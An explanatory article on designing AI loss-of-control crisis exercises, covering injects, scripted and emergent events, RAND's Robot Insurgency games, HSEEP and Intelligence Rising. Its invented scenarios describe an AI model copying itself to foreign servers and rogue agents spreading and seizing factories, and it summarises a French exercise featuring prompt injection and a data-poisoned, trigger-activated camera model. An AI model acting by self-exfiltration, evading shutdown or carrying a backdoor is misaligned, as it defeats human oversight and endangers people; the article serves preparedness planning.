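# Scenario injects and scripted events in AI loss-of-control exercises

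## What injects and starting conditions are, and who uses them in AI exercises

An AI loss-of-control exercise simulates a crisis in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The organisers invent a situation, assign roles to the participants, and usually give them new information during the exercise. Research institutes run these exercises for officials and executives, and some AI companies hold their own.

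In an invented but typical scene, ten people play the ministers of a mid-sized country about a year from now. A member of the organising staff hands them a one-page report from the national cybersecurity agency. An AI company has found a copy of its most capable model running on rented servers abroad, and nobody at the company put it there. The agency thinks the model copied itself and cannot tell whether there are other copies. The ministers have twenty minutes to decide whether to ask the foreign host to cut the servers off, warn allies, tell the public, or wait for better information.

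A tabletop exercise is a discussion, led by a facilitator, in which people in assigned roles work through a simulated crisis. In a wargame, the players' decisions also change the situation that they and others face next. For example, if players acting as ministers have the servers cut off, the next hour of a wargame might open with the servers offline and an angry call from the host government. In a plain tabletop exercise, it would open just as it would have if they had waited. Organisers often use "game" and "exercise" interchangeably for the same session.

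The one-page report is an inject, a piece of information or an event that the organisers give to players during an exercise to prompt a decision. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), a review of the computing literature, describes injects as pre-scripted messages such as an e-mail or a news article. The term also covers injects that a facilitator composes on the spot.

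Starting conditions are the date, AI capabilities, actors, past events and knowledge that the organisers fix before play begins, including what the ministers knew when they sat down. If the organisers had started the scenario a week later, with copies of the AI running in forty countries, the same ten people would have faced a different problem and probably had far fewer options worth trying.

Ground truth is what has really happened in the fictional world, whether or not the players ever learn of it. For example, the model may have copied itself, or a thief may have copied it and made it look that way. An inject can give the players a late, partial or false account of these events. Emergency planners write ground truth down for exercise staff only. The template in the State of Oregon's *Controller/Evaluator Handbook* has a space for it, so that everyone running or assessing the exercise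 works from one account. The *Controller and Evaluator (C/E) Handbook* from CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, also reserves the scenario material for staff.

The person who handed over the page is a controller, a member of the organising staff who delivers injects and keeps the exercise on course. In a small tabletop exercise, the facilitator does this. According to the glossary of the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), controllers direct the pace, supply key data, prompt players to act, and may play people and agencies that are absent from the room. In larger exercises, controllers work from a master scenario events list (MSEL), which gives the time, recipient, purpose and expected response for each inject. NACCHO, the US association of county and city health officials, describes the MSEL as a timeline of expected actions as well as scripted events. The expected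 actions are the organisers' guesses about what players will do, and later injects may depend on those guesses.

Much of this vocabulary comes from US emergency management, whose doctrine is FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020).

A run is one playing of an exercise with one group. The published exercise closest to the cabinet scene had four runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and faced a cyberattack that nobody could attribute. One game week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading.

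### Scripted, conditional and emergent events

A scripted event happens whatever the players do, because the organisers fixed it before play. For example, a newspaper publishes a story about an escaped AI model at the start of the second hour, even if the players acting as ministers have sworn everyone to secrecy.

The organisers also write conditional events in advance, but use them only if a stated trigger occurs during play. For example, they might prepare a page about hospital computers failing, and hand it over only if the ministers get the foreign data centre taken off the network.

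An emergent event is an unscripted result of the players' moves. For example, the foreign minister telephones a neighbouring government, played by another group, and that group becomes alarmed and closes its data links.

Improvisation complicates this. If the ministers try to negotiate with the AI system and no one on the staff foresaw it, somebody has to decide how the system answers, and that person's beliefs about AI will influence the answer. The answer is an emergent event because it grew out of the players' move, but the players did not choose its content.

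Scripting risks railroading, which means steering players to a planned outcome whatever they decide. The newspaper story does not do this, because it rules out only secrecy and leaves the ministers' other options open. Organisers would be railroading the players if they made every attempt to shut down the servers fail so that the model was still loose for the final hour.

In cybersecurity, a linear series of injects seems to be the norm. Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 14 papers in detail, eight of which described the format of their exercises clearly enough to classify. In seven of these, the exercise was a series of injects that participants did not know beforehand.

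### Loss of control and warning shots

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

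Other definitions are narrower or broader. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares several. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, loss of control means that there is no clear path to regaining it. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it far more broadly, to include a system operating beyond the scope its operators intended. Under the bill's definition, a model that copied itself without permission has already caused a loss of control when the ministers read their first page. The Singapore definition makes this depend on whether anyone can still find and delete every copy, which the ministers do not know.

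Stix and colleagues propose treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They place scenarios on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). Deviation, the lowest degree, causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. An AI agent that deletes files it had no permission to touch would probably qualify. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction. They set the upper limit of deviation at the economic threshold US agencies use to identify national-level events, but note that none of their boundaries is exact.

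The middle of that range is the most useful for a crisis exercise, because a deviation rarely needs a cabinet meeting and no cabinet remains to meet after strict loss of control. Organisers also have to decide where on the range ground truth lies at the start and how far it may move during play.

A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm but reveals a danger of much greater harm. A single copied model that a hosting company deletes within the hour would be a warning shot if the model had found a general way past its developer's safeguards, but perhaps not if someone had merely left a server open. Players usually have to act before they know which happened. Stix and colleagues argue that without a clear definition of loss of control, officials may fail to recognise early warning shots, or may raise false alarms over incidents that fall well short of loss of control.

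### What the exercises are for

The best kind of event depends on what the organisers want from the exercise. Four purposes are common, and a single exercise often combines several of them.

When an exercise is meant to test a plan, the emergency that the plan covers has to occur and reach the people the plan names, which gives organisers a strong reason to script it. For AI crises, there may be no plan to test. Players in the runs that Smith and colleagues describe wanted a way to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and they thought the United States had neither thought this through nor built the capabilities for it.

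The work Vykopal and colleagues review is mainly about training people. In their account, trainees use tabletop exercises to practise analysis, decision-making and communication, and organisers deliberately give them more information than they can handle, to reproduce the stress of an emergency. Trainers need enough control over events to ensure that the right person faces the right decision. People also probably learn more from a bad decision if it has bad consequences, which favours conditional events over a fixed script.

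Other organisers want to discover problems that nobody has listed yet. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, a US policy research organisation, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness", meaning finding out what decisions, capabilities and response plans a crisis might demand. A full script seems to limit this search because it includes only the problems its writers thought of. But players facing a fixed crisis can still surprise the organisers by what they ask for, and RAND's notetakers listen for these unexpected requests.

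The last purpose is to persuade an audience, which may be the players or people who read about the exercise afterwards. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise in spring 2025 held by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. It recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, and also cautions that its findings are preliminary. A vivid scripted disaster may well move an audience more than an open-ended game would, but it is weaker evidence. If the organisers decided before play that containment would fail, the players' failure to contain the system is not a finding.

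### Who runs them

RAND's exercises are the "Day After" AGI games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In autumn 2025 Girven counted 52 sessions over the previous year, drawn from nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours, equivalent to 13 or 14 people playing for two hours per session. The undated web page RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a total of "hundreds" of simulations, for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

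RAND publishes after-action reports on groups of these games. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) also covers 26, from April 2025 to May 2026, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17. These sets probably overlap, since a scenario called Business and Civil Society appears in both the loss-of-control report and the economic one. Even if they don't overlap, adding the four Robot Insurgency runs and six runs of another scenario would bring the total to only 79 games, so these reports leave out many of the "hundreds" of games.

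The players include analysts as well as policymakers. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, only one of the twelve players was an official.

The Robot Insurgency report outlines the scenario, the questions put to the players, their backgrounds and the themes of their discussion, but it doesn't include the full briefings or a run-by-run record of decisions. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes before a review for accuracy, so the published findings are somewhat removed from what people said during the games. RAND names the donors that funded its loss-of-control games and says they have no influence over the findings.

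In *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a simulation it held on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. Participants first reviewed the institute's research on AI risks. Then, in roles that included the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, they received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had reached AGI. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. The account doesn't include participant numbers, the text of the injects or a record of what the teams decided. It names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as the funder of the next phase of the research. Its main conclusion is that governments'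 current ways of handling crises may be too slow for threats from AI and too dependent on clear information. That may be right, but the organisers built the time pressure and ambiguity into the scenario.

Intelligence Rising is one of the older exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on its facilitators' experience of overseeing 43 games in four years.

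Least is known about the AI companies. Maria Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The companies' concern, as Curi describes it, is a public and political revolt against the industry, and "day after" here does not refer to RAND's method. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down. The work includes red-teaming, in which people look for the worst that could happen, but its main focus is educating members of Congress before they write new rules, which is closer to persuasion than to practice at stopping a runaway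 system.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. The spokesperson did not confirm that the exercises concern a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's article contains no scenario texts, dates, lists of players or results, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the companies use injects, or whether anyone has rehearsed the technical and political sides of containment together.

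Designers disagree most about how to handle moves that nobody expected, such as players acting as ministers shutting down every data centre in their country before the second inject arrives. Some think organisers should script events in advance, so that every group faces the same crisis and their decisions can be compared. Others think events should emerge from the players' moves, because people learn little about deciding when their decisions change nothing. A third group thinks organisers should write the events beforehand but let stated triggers or a roll of the dice determine which ones occur.

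## The case for scripted events

Suppose a government has ten ministers in a room for two hours and wants to know whether they can decide in time to have a runaway AI model switched off on servers abroad. If the organisers describe the model's escape and leave everything else to the players, the group may spend the whole session on what to tell the press, and the government won't learn whether they can. With a script, a foreign official telephones forty minutes in, offers to cut the power to the servers, and needs a yes or no.

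Exercise planners script events mainly to guarantee that the events they need will occur. In FEMA's doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP), a master scenario events list (MSEL) is meant to ensure that "necessary events happen so that all objectives are met".

Scripting also suits busy participants. Ministers and chief executives rarely give up a whole day, and in a two-hour session a fifteen-minute pause is a serious loss. If the organisers write every briefing beforehand, play doesn't have to stop while the staff work out what would happen next.

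Finally, a script lets organizers compare runs. If one cabinet accepts the foreign official's offer and the next refuses it, the two groups at least faced the same decision. Without a script, the second cabinet might never have received the offer, or might have received it only after the model had spread to other countries.

### How HSEEP builds an exercise from its objective

Planners who follow HSEEP choose an objective before they choose a disaster. The objective has to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In FEMA's example, staff of the fictional Central City must send out a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing about a hazardous material spill, using the city's notification system and following the communications annex of its emergency plan. An observer with a watch and a copy of the annex can tell whether they succeeded.

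Next, the planners list the tasks that make up the objective and prepare an evaluation guide, a form for observers to record how the players perform each task. They do this early because the tasks determine what the scenario must contain. If the alert needs a senior official's approval, for example, the spill has to happen while that official is playing. The planners can then settle the details of the spill, which should be plausible and hard enough to challenge the staff.

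The planners also write down the expected action, which is what the players should do if they follow their own plans, and then choose an inject that should prompt it. For example, a call from a bystander who has seen a tanker overturn might prompt the staff to start drafting the alert. The student manual for the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2021) includes a simple way to arrange the sequence. Planners mark out a timeline on a wall, write each event, decision and action on a card, using a different colour for each organisation, and place each card at the point where they expect its contents to happen. The cards then become the entries in the MSEL.

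During play, controllers deliver the injects by telephone, e-mail or radio, or in person. In large exercises, many of them work together in a room called a simulation cell. Controllers are supposed to act their parts, so a caller who reports an explosion should sound like someone who has just seen one. Observers record what the players did and when, compare it with the expected action, and pass their notes to whoever writes the after-action report. A complex exercise across several jurisdictions may need hundreds of controllers.

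FEMA divides the entries in an MSEL into three types. An inject, in this narrower sense, is an event that the control staff introduce to build up the fictional setting or keep play moving. An expected action is a placeholder that shows controllers when to expect a player action, such as police and fire crews reaching the scene of an explosion. A contingency inject gives the players another chance to meet the objective when a key player does not do what the planners expected. The MSEL manager, a member of the control staff, decides whether to release it.

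The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* manual has two examples of contingency injects that differ in how much they help the players. In one, the public alert should have gone out but nobody has received it, so a controller sends an actor to ask a player whether anyone is going to warn the affected areas. The player still has to work out what to do. In the other, the players fail to identify a chemical, and the controllers tell them what it is. Evaluators can still test everything that depends on knowing the chemical, but they can no longer see whether the players would have identified it themselves.

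A contingency inject is a conditional event because it occurs only if a player misses a step. But it is meant to return play to the expected course, whereas designers who favour conditional events usually want triggers that take play in a new direction.

The full apparatus is meant for operations-based exercises, in which people perform their emergency tasks, such as dispatching ambulances. For discussions, FEMA lists a situation manual, which gives all participants the background, and a facilitator guide. The course manual also allows for an MSEL in a complex discussion. Most published AI exercises are discussions, and their scripts can be as short as two briefings and a list of questions.

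### One complete MSEL entry

The Massachusetts *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* is a one-page template for a single event. Here are its fields, filled in for the invented cabinet scene as they might look after a run. Before play, the staff would write everything except the actual time and the notes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exercise name and date | Copied Model, 12 March |
| Event # | 4 |
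| Event time (expected) | 14:40 |
| Event time (actual) | 14:43 |
| Via | Telephone |
| Objective(s) | Within 20 minutes of a foreign government's offer to switch off the servers, ministers accept or refuse it and name the person who will reply. |
| Who delivers? | Controller playing a duty officer in the host country's interior ministry |
| Recipient player(s) | Foreign minister |
| Event description | The host government has found the rented servers and can cut their power. It does not know what is running on them. |
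| Inject | "We can switch the machines off, but I need a formal request from you in the next twenty minutes. After that I have to send my people home. Do you want us to do it?" |
| Expected action(s) | The foreign minister tells the group about the call. Ministers ask the cybersecurity agency whether there are other copies and whether a power cut would destroy evidence. They decide, and the foreign minister calls back. |
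| Notes on actions | Foreign minister told the group at 14:52. Nobody asked about evidence. |
| Expected outcome | A clear yes or no before the deadline, from someone with the authority to give it |
| Notes on outcome | Accepted at 15:01. Ministers spent six minutes arguing about who could authorise the request. |

The ministers would have met this objective equally well by refusing the offer, and it is not at all clear that accepting is right. The power cut might stop the only copy, or it might erase the records that would have led investigators to five others. If the planners had listed "ministers accept the offer" as the expected outcome, an evaluator would have had to mark a careful refusal as a failure.

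The entry could also include a contingency inject. If the foreign minister has told no one about the call ten minutes after taking it, a controller playing her assistant comes in and asks what to tell the duty officer. In the run recorded above, she spoke up with one minute to spare. The assistant's question would have reminded her of the offer without telling her how to answer it.

Central City's staff can look up who approves an alert, but these ministers may have no plan to consult. An exercise can still expose the kind of gap shown by the six-minute argument about authority. A method made for testing plans may or may not fit AI crises in general, but the steps for writing an inject do not depend on having a plan.

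### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's "Day After" AGI exercises use a much lighter script. Smith and colleagues describe a two-hour tabletop exercise for 10 to 16 players, who do not have to prepare. A facilitator leads them through a prewritten scenario in two turns. RAND kept the exercise small so that it could repeat it with many kinds of people, because it thought such an uncertain subject called for a wide range of experience.

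In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, using intelligence reports and publicly available information, and answers their questions. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it moves in an unexpected direction. The expert briefs the players again, they discuss what to do, and at the end the facilitator asks them to reassess their first-turn decisions. Some sessions also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. In effect, the players receive two large injects with a long discussion after each.

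In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The organisers asked each player to represent the interests of their post without imitating anyone who had held it.

The first turn opens after a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems in the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody can establish who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on whom to hold responsible, how to respond, and how to prevent another attack.

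The second turn opens a week later in the game, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they do not communicate. The players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what to do next.

The four runs took place over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and every group received both turns.

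#### What withholding the culprit revealed

Because the organisers named no culprit in the first turn, the players had to consider several possibilities at once, and their preferred responses conflicted. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players thought they might need a broad international coalition and would want China in it. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The players pointed out that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

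They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Smith and colleagues list rapid attribution, the ability to work out quickly who is behind an attack, as a key need. The exercise almost had to produce that result, since the organisers gave the players a crisis without identifying the culprit. The clash between the possible responses is more informative because the script did not specify it, and the players might have settled on a single cautious response that suited every culprit. If the exercise had opened with the rogue agents already identified, it would probably have missed this clash, because no one would have had a reason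 to plan for a confrontation with China.

#### What stayed the same across the four runs

In all four runs, players discussed who was behind the attack, worried about further attacks, and doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable systems. Once they knew about the agents, every group wanted a way to fight back, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four groups also thought cooperation with China would be vital. Two groups chose to discuss how the public would react. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications the response would rely on.

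A common script lets organisers compare groups. If every group asks for the same thing after the same briefing, the request is less likely to be one person's pet concern. An organiser who learns that three out of four groups overlooked their telephones can also write an inject about it for the next exercise.

The differences between the runs are harder to interpret, partly because the groups differed so much. Two of the 14 players in the first run were current or former officials, compared with all 11 in the fourth. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the proposed courses of action, to sharpen the discussion in light of earlier runs. They describe the four runs as the same scenario with different participants, but acknowledge the changes in a footnote, without listing them.

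Improving an exercise between runs makes sense if the aim is a good discussion, but it weakens any comparison of the runs. Something that came up only in the fourth run might have come from the officials in the room or from a new sentence in the briefing. Four runs could not have settled much anyway, but a frozen script would have ruled out the second explanation. FEMA expects planners of a single exercise to make no major changes to its design or documents once they reach the final planning meeting. A series of runs meant for comparison probably needs a stricter rule that also covers minor changes.

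RAND also plans to vary the scenario in future runs. Players may be able to attribute the attack quickly, or may face it with better-protected infrastructure. This could be a very good use of a script. If groups that know the culprit from the start still cannot agree on a response, slow attribution was not the main obstacle to agreement. The test would work only if the rest of the briefing stayed the same.

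### Scripted AI security exercises in the United States and France

Cybersecurity agencies have used scripts for AI incidents that are closer to their ordinary work. CISA held the two exercises in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* with companies, other parts of the US government and international participants. CISA says about 150 specialists were involved across the two.

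CISA ran the first exercise in June 2024, with more than 50 participants over four hours. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes a three-module scenario in which hackers bypassed an AI defence agent that an organisation had customised for its email system. CISA has since published its scenario material. The law firm Alston & Bird highlights two situations from it, a phishing campaign that uses AI and attackers tricking an employee into downloading a malicious generative AI model.

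In the second exercise, CISA tested a draft of its AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. Testing a draft playbook is the clearest case for a script, because the agency learns nothing about a step unless an event requires participants to use it.

The French exercise took place on 11 February 2025, as part of the AI Action Summit. *AI & Cyber* (2025), a briefing for facilitators by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, is marked "Do not distribute to the players" and sets out the plot in three phases. In the first, which is over before the players begin, a state-sponsored attacker breaks into a fictional AI supplier and poisons the training data of one of its models, corrupting it so that the model will later misbehave.

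The other two phases happen during play. Opportunistic criminals exploit a publicly known weakness in the supplier's office assistant to steal confidential data from a fictional finance company. They use prompt injection, feeding the assistant text that contains hidden instructions. The stolen data then appears online. Meanwhile, the poisoned model is analysing security-camera footage at a fictional airport. The attacker shows the cameras an image that activates the model's hidden behaviour, the system raises a false alarm, and the airport evacuates.

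The secrecy matters more here than in a simple drill. Players who knew about the poisoned model would treat the airport's alarm as false from the start, so the organisers could not find out how long people take to suspect the cameras.

In both countries' scenarios, human attackers abuse or corrupt AI systems, and no system acts on aims of its own. Responders can draw on existing habits, such as isolating a machine, warning other firms and calling the supplier, so it is easier to write sensible expected actions than it would be for an AI that is copying itself. The French plot fixes the attackers' behaviour and also the evacuation that follows the false alarm, although alert players might have distrusted the cameras in time to keep the airport open.

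### The railroading objection

Robot Insurgency is open to the same complaint on a larger scale. In the second turn, players learn that the agents have spread around the world, whatever they decided in the first. A group that wanted data centres isolated on the first day gets the same news as a group that spent the turn preparing to confront China. Players who notice this may stop putting much effort into their decisions. Because the spread is scripted, it is also not evidence that early containment fails.

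This troubles me less because a good part of the second briefing concerns what happened before the first turn. Nothing the players recommended could have changed who launched the attack, so the organisers take no decision away from them by revealing that AI agents did it. The spread of the agents is different, because a fast and well-aimed shutdown might have slowed it.

Planners can answer that the spread was likely anyway, since the players in all four runs doubted that the country could carry out a wide shutdown. Their doubts make the second briefing plausible, though they don't show that every response would have failed. A better answer is that RAND runs the exercise to identify the capabilities and plans that such a crisis requires, so every group needs to face the uncontrolled agents. The exercise still makes some use of the players' first decisions, because the facilitator asks them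 to reassess those decisions at the end.

If the second turn depended on the players' response in the first, the organisers would also have to estimate how far the agents would spread after each possible response, with little evidence to go on. Players would probably take the result as showing whether they had decided well, when it was only the organisers' guess.

Planners also point out that they script the events and leave the players free to respond. In *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, Riecker treats anticipating players' responses as part of the design. He recommends clear injects, contingency injects for players who respond unexpectedly, and experienced staff who can rescue an exercise that still goes wrong.

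This defence works well for Central City. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* manual instructs planners to word messages carefully to get the planned results, and to use contingency injects to bring play back to the expected course. Steering staff towards a public alert is good training when the city's own emergency plan requires one. But if ministers are dealing with an escaped AI model and have no plan, the expected course may be little more than the scriptwriters' opinion about what a sensible government would do.

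Contingency injects also help only when players do too little. When players act sooner than the planners expected, the HSEEP rule is to note the time and let play continue. That works if an alert goes out five minutes early. But suppose the ministers in the cabinet scene telephone the host government themselves and get the servers shut off by half past two. The controllers can cancel event 4 and credit the ministers with the decision. But if events 5 to 9 assume that the model was still running at three o'clock, the staff have to drop them, rewrite them on the spot, or invent a reason why the servers are still on.

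## The case for events that emerge from play

A wargame designer would let the ministers' success stand. If they get the servers shut off by half past two, the servers stay off, and the staff work out the consequences. The AI company might complain that the power cut erased the records it needed to find other copies, or the host government might ask why nobody warned it about what it was hosting. The staff drop events 5 to 9, and the ministers spend the next hour on problems caused by their own actions.

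The American naval analyst Peter Perla's definition of a wargame includes the condition that events affect the players' decisions and those decisions affect events in turn. It appears in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), which Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend to anyone new to the field. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) and *Shall We Play a Game?*, a paper on language models in wargames by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, use almost the same definition. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise would not meet it because the exercise's second turn is fixed.

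Designers expect players to decide differently when they have to face the consequences. A minister who gets an angry call because she ordered a shutdown will probably think harder before her next order. She has less reason to if the call would have come whatever she decided. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the decision game, in which players respond to a prompt and explain their reasoning, and their answers don't change the scenario. They think this format is quick to build and good for collecting data. But it can't show how one decision limits the next, which may be most of the difficulty in a crisis over a spreading AI system.

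In a loss-of-control crisis, the company, its government and a rival government all make decisions at once, each based on what it thinks the others are doing. A scriptwriter has to guess all of these decisions alone. Avin (2024), one of the designers of the game Intelligence Rising, argues that expert predictions tend to be poor because of bias, partial perspectives and hidden feedback between events. He counts role-play among the most promising alternatives if it is realistic and draws on data.

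Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to run crisis games for American officials in the 1960s, observed that however careful people are, they cannot list the things that would never occur to them. Scriptwriters have this problem, and it is worse for AI crises than for chemical spills because there are so few past cases to copy. Players have limited imaginations too, but a dozen of them with conflicting goals will probably come up with some moves that the organisers missed.

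Perla wrote that no two games can be the same, because players' decisions and their outcomes interact, and he accepted this drawback. It is a considerable one for an organiser who wants to put the same question to four cabinets.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The standard example of a script overriding play is Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command held that summer to test new ways of fighting. It combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres, involved some 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. The American side, Blue, faced a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side, Red. General William Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters beforehand that Red would play freely and could win.

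Van Riper expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. After Blue issued an ultimatum, Van Riper struck first with a salvo of cruise missiles and attacks by small boats. By most accounts, Blue lost 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers stopped play, refloated the fleet and carried on. They told Red to switch on its air-defence radars, which made them easy for Blue to destroy, and forbade Red to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command partway through. By mid-August, the *Army Times* had reported his complaint that the organisers had rigged the exercise.

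General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the reset, arguing that if Blue stayed dead after the first day, its people would sit idle for the rest of the exercise and the command could not try anything else it had planned. Live troops had travelled to make their landings and could not wait for the exercise to be run again. Kernan's deputy, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, denied that anyone had rigged the results.

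Pace's argument justifies refloating the fleet. The command had already learned that its fleet was vulnerable to a surprise attack, and it could record that result and still use the remaining days. The argument is a much weaker defense of the restrictions on Red, because they decided who would win the second time. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its own report that the limits on Red's free play had led to a scripted end state and a Blue victory, so that victory could hardly count as evidence for the new ways of fighting.

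Organisers of an AI exercise can avoid this problem by resetting play openly. In the cabinet scene, the facilitator could record that the ministers got the servers shut off and then say, "That worked. Now suppose there was a second copy." The ministers keep the credit for the shutdown, everyone gets a new problem to work on, and nobody has to invent a reason why the shutdown failed.

### How Intelligence Rising produces a crisis

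Intelligence Rising had its first trial in 2017 and began as a free-form exercise in 2018. Its designers made it more rigid in 2019. Its player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, calls it a "sandbox". Gruetzemacher and colleagues class it as a tabletop exercise, but it is a wargame in the sense used here.

Four teams usually play, two as governments (such as the United States and China) and two as technology companies (such as Alphabet and Tencent). A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each turn represents two years.

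Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. Because it has only two actions, it must leave some problems alone. All the teams commit before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep either kind of decision secret. The facilitator then resolves all the decisions together, using each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, and often a roll of the dice.

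Teams do research to move up a "technology tree" with two lanes, one for systems that model language and the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The designers call the top of the tree radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New products also bring "concerns", which are harmful side effects that the designers wrote in advance and that players can try to reduce.

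A crisis can build from these parts without anyone scheduling it. Suppose Alphabet keeps its most advanced research secret. The Chinese government is behind in research but ahead in cyber power, so it uses an action to hack Alphabet, and the roll succeeds. Two blocs are now close to the top of the tree. Each has reason to fear that the other will get there first, and neither wants to spend research effort on safety. On the last turn, both deploy their AI systems. Each team rolls for the safety of its own system, and the story ends badly if either system is unsafe.

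In Intelligence Rising, loss of control comes at the end of the game, often as a die roll that decides the outcome. Players spend hours on decisions that make a dangerous system more or less likely, but little or no time trying to stop one that is already out of control. The game is therefore much better evidence about how a crisis might start than about how a cabinet would contain it.

The facilitators still add events. They can announce a research breakthrough as an independent discovery, and they introduce start-up companies as outside shocks. The United States holds an election every second turn. The facilitator considers factors such as unemployment and foreign interference, and then a die roll decides the result. If the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team privately whether it intends to comply.

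More important, the facilitators decide what the players' free-form actions achieve. The paper acknowledges that facilitators differed, for example over how to resolve the nationalisation of a company or how safe to make an advanced system. When players try to nationalise Microsoft, the facilitator's view of American politics largely determines whether they succeed.

*The Endgame*, a lighter game by D. Scott Phoenix with about 40 players, gives some idea of what happens with fewer rules. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer who played a test version says that teams simply declared their moves, with no explicit limit on how much they did in a turn. Players couldn't tell what the game master would allow. Three people playing "The Public" could only complain for two rounds, then launched some sort of coup against the US government, which the game never resolved. The designer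 suggests making teams spend resources such as computing power and money on their moves. Intelligence Rising's limit of two actions serves a similar purpose.

### What recurred in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. All 43 used the structured version of the game, so they don't show how the free-form version performed. Three facilitators, who had also helped design the game, independently listed what they had seen, and a fourth author led them in grouping their answers.

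Theft was among the most common events. Teams stole AI models or the secrets behind them, often without the victim's knowledge, and players who had neglected security found out near the end that a rival had caught up. Companies raced each other whenever research was public. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc launched an attack to stop the leader from reaching the top of the tree. Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and when teams signed one, somebody usually defected.

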